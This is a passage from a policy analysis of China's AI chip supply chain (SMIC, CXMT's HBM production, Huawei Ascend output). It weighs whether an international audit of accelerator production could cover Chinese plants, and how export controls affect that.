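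SMIC is also slower than TSMC. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Ascend processors, compared with about three months for similar nodes at TSMC. If the plants made 1.5 million accelerators a year, they would hold unfinished parts for about a million at any time. Inspectors would have to count that stock on their first day, or Huawei could later pass off new chips as part of it.

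Huawei is building its own fabs. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* cites a 2025 Financial Times report that three plants were under construction and could together make more than SMIC's comparable lines. A year later, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry. The new plants may be late, or they may not count as foundries because they make chips only for Huawei.

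### CXMT and the shortage of HBM

CXMT is already a large maker of ordinary DRAM. Its share of DRAM revenue rose from 4 to 10 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, expect CXMT to reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, close to Micron's 385,000.

Very little of that capacity makes HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel, who write for SemiAnalysis, estimate the wafers CXMT assigns to it as follows:

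| End of year | HBM wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 |

CXMT also loses most of its HBM to defects. For eight-die stacks of HBM3, an older generation than the B300 uses, Wang and colleagues assume that 35 per cent of DRAM dies work and 70 per cent of stacking succeeds, for an overall yield of about 25 per cent. Later, in October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited two people who said that as little as 20 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E output was usable. Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026) gives Reuters' range as 20 to 30 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent at SK hynix.

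If CXMT matched SK hynix's yield, it could nearly triple its HBM output without processing more wafers. Foreign estimates of its wafer capacity are therefore poor predictors of how many HBM stacks it will make.

CXMT has little commercial reason to expand HBM production quickly. Wang and colleagues calculate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM gives it more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and at a better margin. Its share prospectus doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect it to expand HBM production anyway, because the Chinese government wants the memory and state investors own well over 30 per cent of the company.

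Reports differ on how far CXMT had got with HBM by late 2026. In August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had made small quantities of HBM3E. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. A second company, XMC of Wuhan, is also starting production, but Epoch AI assumes it makes only a tenth as much as CXMT.

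### What remains of the stockpile

Chinese firms got through 2025 largely on the HBM they had bought before the December 2024 controls. Epoch AI puts that stockpile at about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each. This is compatible with the 11.4 million that SemiAnalysis attributed to Samsung, since other makers' stacks reached China too. To estimate how much was left, Epoch AI in effect drew up a material balance from outside:

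- It assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of the stacks, or 10.4 million.
- In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei built about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. At a packaging yield of 80 per cent, they used up 7.6 million stacks.
- The remaining 2.8 million were enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs in 2026, after packaging losses.

The result is very sensitive to the first assumption. The remainder would be enough for only 150,000 accelerators if Huawei got 70 per cent of the stockpile, but 410,000 if it got 90 per cent. Inspectors with Huawei's stock records could determine the actual share in a day.

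Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates it from unusual revenue growth at two distributors and calls the result highly speculative. Wang and colleagues describe two routes, based on conversations with people in the industry. Some Chinese firms buy through foreign offices or partners in third countries. Others import partly assembled modules that the rules still allow, then remove the HBM and mount it beside Chinese processors. An audit that recorded an HBM stack only when a packager first used it would miss this reuse, so inspectors would need to keep tracking the stack's serial number.

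### Packaging is the easier part

China has more experience in packaging than in either of the other layers. Foreign chip companies have sent assembly work to JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades, and Wang and colleagues report that Tongfu works closely with CXMT on HBM.

Equipment is also easier to get. Epoch AI found that US controls cover the tools for filling vertical holes with copper but not most machines for aligning and bonding chips. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of advanced bonders, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter.

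Huawei plans to rely on packaging for most of its performance gains. It aims to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase transistor density by only about 20 per cent. Most of the gain must therefore come from larger dies or more dies in each package. From 2030, Huawei also intends to stack logic dies. If each accelerator contains more dies, inspectors who assume two per accelerator will overestimate the number of accelerators and underestimate the power of each.

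### How many accelerators China makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from about 800,000 in 2025. The Decoder cites a SemiAnalysis figure for 2025 that is almost the same. The table breaks down the 2026 estimate by memory source. The last column uses Epoch AI's performance figures to give the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power.

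| Model | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The total of 880,000 H100-equivalents is less than 4 per cent of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia, and no more than 6 per cent even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges.

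The third row may be too high. CXMT was still preparing for volume production in late October, and Downing found none a month later. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei would make about 1.26 million.

Huawei's own plans from 2025 were lower still. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a target of up to 1.6 million dies for 2026, including dies already in stock, which is enough for up to 800,000 accelerators at two dies each. Epoch AI notes that the Wall Street Journal later reported a plan to ship 1.5 million units. The best range for 2026 is therefore roughly 0.8 million to 1.5 million accelerators, and the more recent evidence favours the upper half.

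Other Chinese designers add to this. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon wanted to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, but needed SMIC wafers and scarce HBM to do so. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 per cent of the computing power of China's domestic chips, which would put the national total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

HBM supply limits this output. Half of Huawei's accelerators for 2026 do not use HBM, so they read data much more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from about 3 times to 9 times, so the weakness of Huawei's individual chips will matter more.

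Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimated that it had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Horinger's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre had about that much in August 2024. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 would fill eleven sites the size of Horinger.

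Horinger also uses a lot of electricity for its computing power, at 170 megawatts or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a cluster of Ascends equal to 10,000 H100s would need about 21 megawatts, twice the level above which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably spot a data centre that nobody has tried to hide. Huawei's older chips are therefore easier to find in use than Nvidia's newer ones.

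### A count without China

An audit of every plant outside China would miss roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. That is small compared with Nvidia's output, but more than a hundred times what Baker treats as enough for a serious violation. It is also about equal to the million untraced chips that Koopmanschap and Barten took as a rough limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

For now, inspectors could still trace part of China's output through foreign records. Accelerators that use foreign HBM provide over 40 per cent of Huawei's computing power in 2026, and inspectors could look up those HBM stacks in the records of the Korean plants that made them. They will lose this option as the stockpile of foreign HBM runs out and CXMT expands.

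A complete count would need inspectors inside China. The locations below come mainly from company announcements and press reports.

| Layer | Company and site | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | SMIC: Shanghai | In production |
| Logic | Fabs tied to Huawei: Shenzhen | Output unclear |
| Memory | CXMT: Hefei and Beijing | DRAM in production; little HBM |
| Memory | CXMT: Shanghai | Production due to start in 2027 |
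| Memory | XMC: Wuhan | Starting HBM production |
| Packaging | Tongfu: Nantong | In production |
| Packaging | JCET and SJ Semiconductor: Jiangyin | In production |

China's supply chain adds nine sites to the 20 already in production elsewhere, counting each company's operations in one town as one site. Inspectors could handle nine more, but access depends on the Chinese government, which would have strong reasons to refuse. An honest declaration from SMIC or Huawei would list foreign machines, smuggled memory and the companies that supplied them, and the United States could use it to close the remaining gaps in its export controls. China would probably want a promise that nobody would use the declarations for that purpose, which the United States would find hard to give.

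In China, packaging plants would also be a better place for inspectors to start than HBM plants, with SMIC's wafer records as a check. HBM plants are the best first checkpoint elsewhere, but in China they would miss the 950PR, which is half of Huawei's accelerators. SMIC's records would be less independent than the ones TSMC, Samsung and Nvidia keep, because state investors hold large stakes in both SMIC and CXMT, and the government could have the two companies agree on a false figure.

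If China refused, other governments would have to rely on outside estimates like Epoch AI's. Those may be good enough while China makes a few per cent of the total, but they could become inadequate by 2030. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents that year in a deliberately optimistic scenario, in which CXMT and its Chinese rivals start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30 per cent of them for HBM. Nvidia may make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents as early as 2028. But an agreement that capped production only at the audited plants would raise China's share further, and a stricter cap would make the other parties less willing to tolerate an uncounted producer.

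### The argument for keeping production concentrated

Some researchers want governments to stop more supply chains from forming. One is Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the draft treaty on AI chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) assumes that governments may one day want to restrain AI development even if they don't want to now. To enforce limits, they would have to know where new chips go, which is practical only while a few plants make them. Barnett therefore calls concentration a "governance asset that should be actively preserved".

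The case for acting early is that a government can lift an export control in a week but can't easily take back a working fab or the skills of the people who run it. Nobody knows how much spread would be too much, so Barnett recommends caution even before there are clear warning signs. The main tool would be export controls on chipmaking equipment. At a minimum, governments should let that equipment go only to places likely to accept inspection later.

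That minimum is hard to apply to China, the country that matters most. Barnett expects any agreement to rest on the United States and China, each bringing in its allies. If China is a likely party, the rule would seem to let it buy the equipment. If it is not, the agreement would lack one of the two countries it depends on. Barnett thinks leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive verification today but might accept it to avoid a catastrophic race, as Washington and Moscow did under the START nuclear treaties despite deep distrust. Governments would then have to decide on equipment sales years before they learned whether China would let inspectors in.

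### Moving production out of Taiwan

Many governments see the same concentration as a danger. In 2021, the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that 92 per cent of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nm was in Taiwan, and that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. Taiwan is prone to earthquakes, and one in January 2025 cost TSMC about NT$5.3 billion. A Chinese blockade or invasion would do far more damage. The US Congress set aside $39 billion in 2022 to subsidise domestic chip plants, and Japan and the European Union have paid for plants too.

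Supporters of an audit have their own reason to worry about a war in Taiwan. It would stop most of the production they want to count, end any chance of an agreement with China, and sharply increase SMIC's share of the remaining output.

The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because a supply chain can spread to more countries without spreading to more companies. TSMC's new fabs in Arizona are an example, and would also pass Barnett's test if the United States joined the agreement. Inspectors would need the consent of each new country's government, which is a real but manageable difficulty among allies.

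Whether to bring in new companies is harder to decide. If Samsung, Intel and Rapidus made accelerator dies in volume, inspectors would have more processes to learn and more places to look for diversion. But a false declaration by TSMC would distort the total less, and a customer that used two foundries would have records of both. A new producer outside the agreement, wherever it is, would be a greater danger to an audit than new producers inside it.

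### Whether export controls speed up China's chain

Export controls, the tool Barnett recommends, may also have a side effect. Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers the customers they lacked. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company's business in China has "dropped to zero", as Tom's Hardware reports, and Chinese AI companies have had to buy from Huawei and its domestic rivals. James describes the result as a captive AI market for SMIC, which used 93.7 per cent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised its prices. Zhang (2026) makes the same case in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, writing that tighter controls are accelerating self-sufficiency and citing a sevenfold rise in CXMT's quarterly revenue in a year.

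The revenue figures are weaker evidence than they look. In the first quarter of 2026, CXMT's prices rose by about 57 per cent while its memory shipments grew by only 11 per cent, according to Wang and colleagues. A worldwide shortage, from which Samsung and Micron also profited, explains most of CXMT's revenue growth. SMIC's third-quarter growth came partly from power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which don't do an accelerator's calculations.

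China's ambitions also predate the strictest controls. The city of Hefei paid about 80 per cent of the first phase of CXMT's original project in 2016 and kept funding the company through almost a decade of losses. In another Global Times article, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, Ma (2026) quotes industry observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible whether the United States tightens or relaxes its rules. If they are right, relaxing the rules would not restore the concentrated supply chain.

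The critics have a better case on HBM. Wang and colleagues think that Chinese designers would still choose foreign HBM if they could get it. Without the December 2024 controls, CXMT would have had fewer buyers for stacks with a yield of 25 per cent, and less pressure from the government to make them.

Supporters reply that the controls prevent far more Chinese output than they encourage. Epoch AI concludes that the controls have made Huawei's progress harder, slower and more expensive, both by limiting its HBM and by keeping SMIC on older processes until at least the end of the decade. The US think tank CFR probably overstates the gap when it argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch AI's figures, a hundredfold increase from 2026 would give Huawei 88 million H100-equivalents, close to Nvidia's projected output for 2028. But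 Huawei has no realistic way to grow that fast, so the broader conclusion still stands.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about access to computing power for AI, not chips as such. By that standard, they can succeed even if SMIC builds more fabs, as long as China has less computing power than it would have had without them. An auditor also has to consider the fabs, because someone could make uncounted chips in any of them.

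Export controls on chipmaking equipment help an audit by holding back Chinese plants that inspectors can't enter, whereas controls on finished accelerators push Chinese buyers towards those plants' output. If Nvidia sold three million H200s to China, they would appear in the records of TSMC and the memory makers, but Ascend accelerators with parts from SMIC and CXMT would not. However, CFR calculates that such a sale would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, and inspectors at the plants could not see where the chips went after they crossed the border. A government that mainly wanted to keep a future count possible would therefore put equipment controls first and extend them to bonding machines, which US rules still leave mostly uncontrolled.
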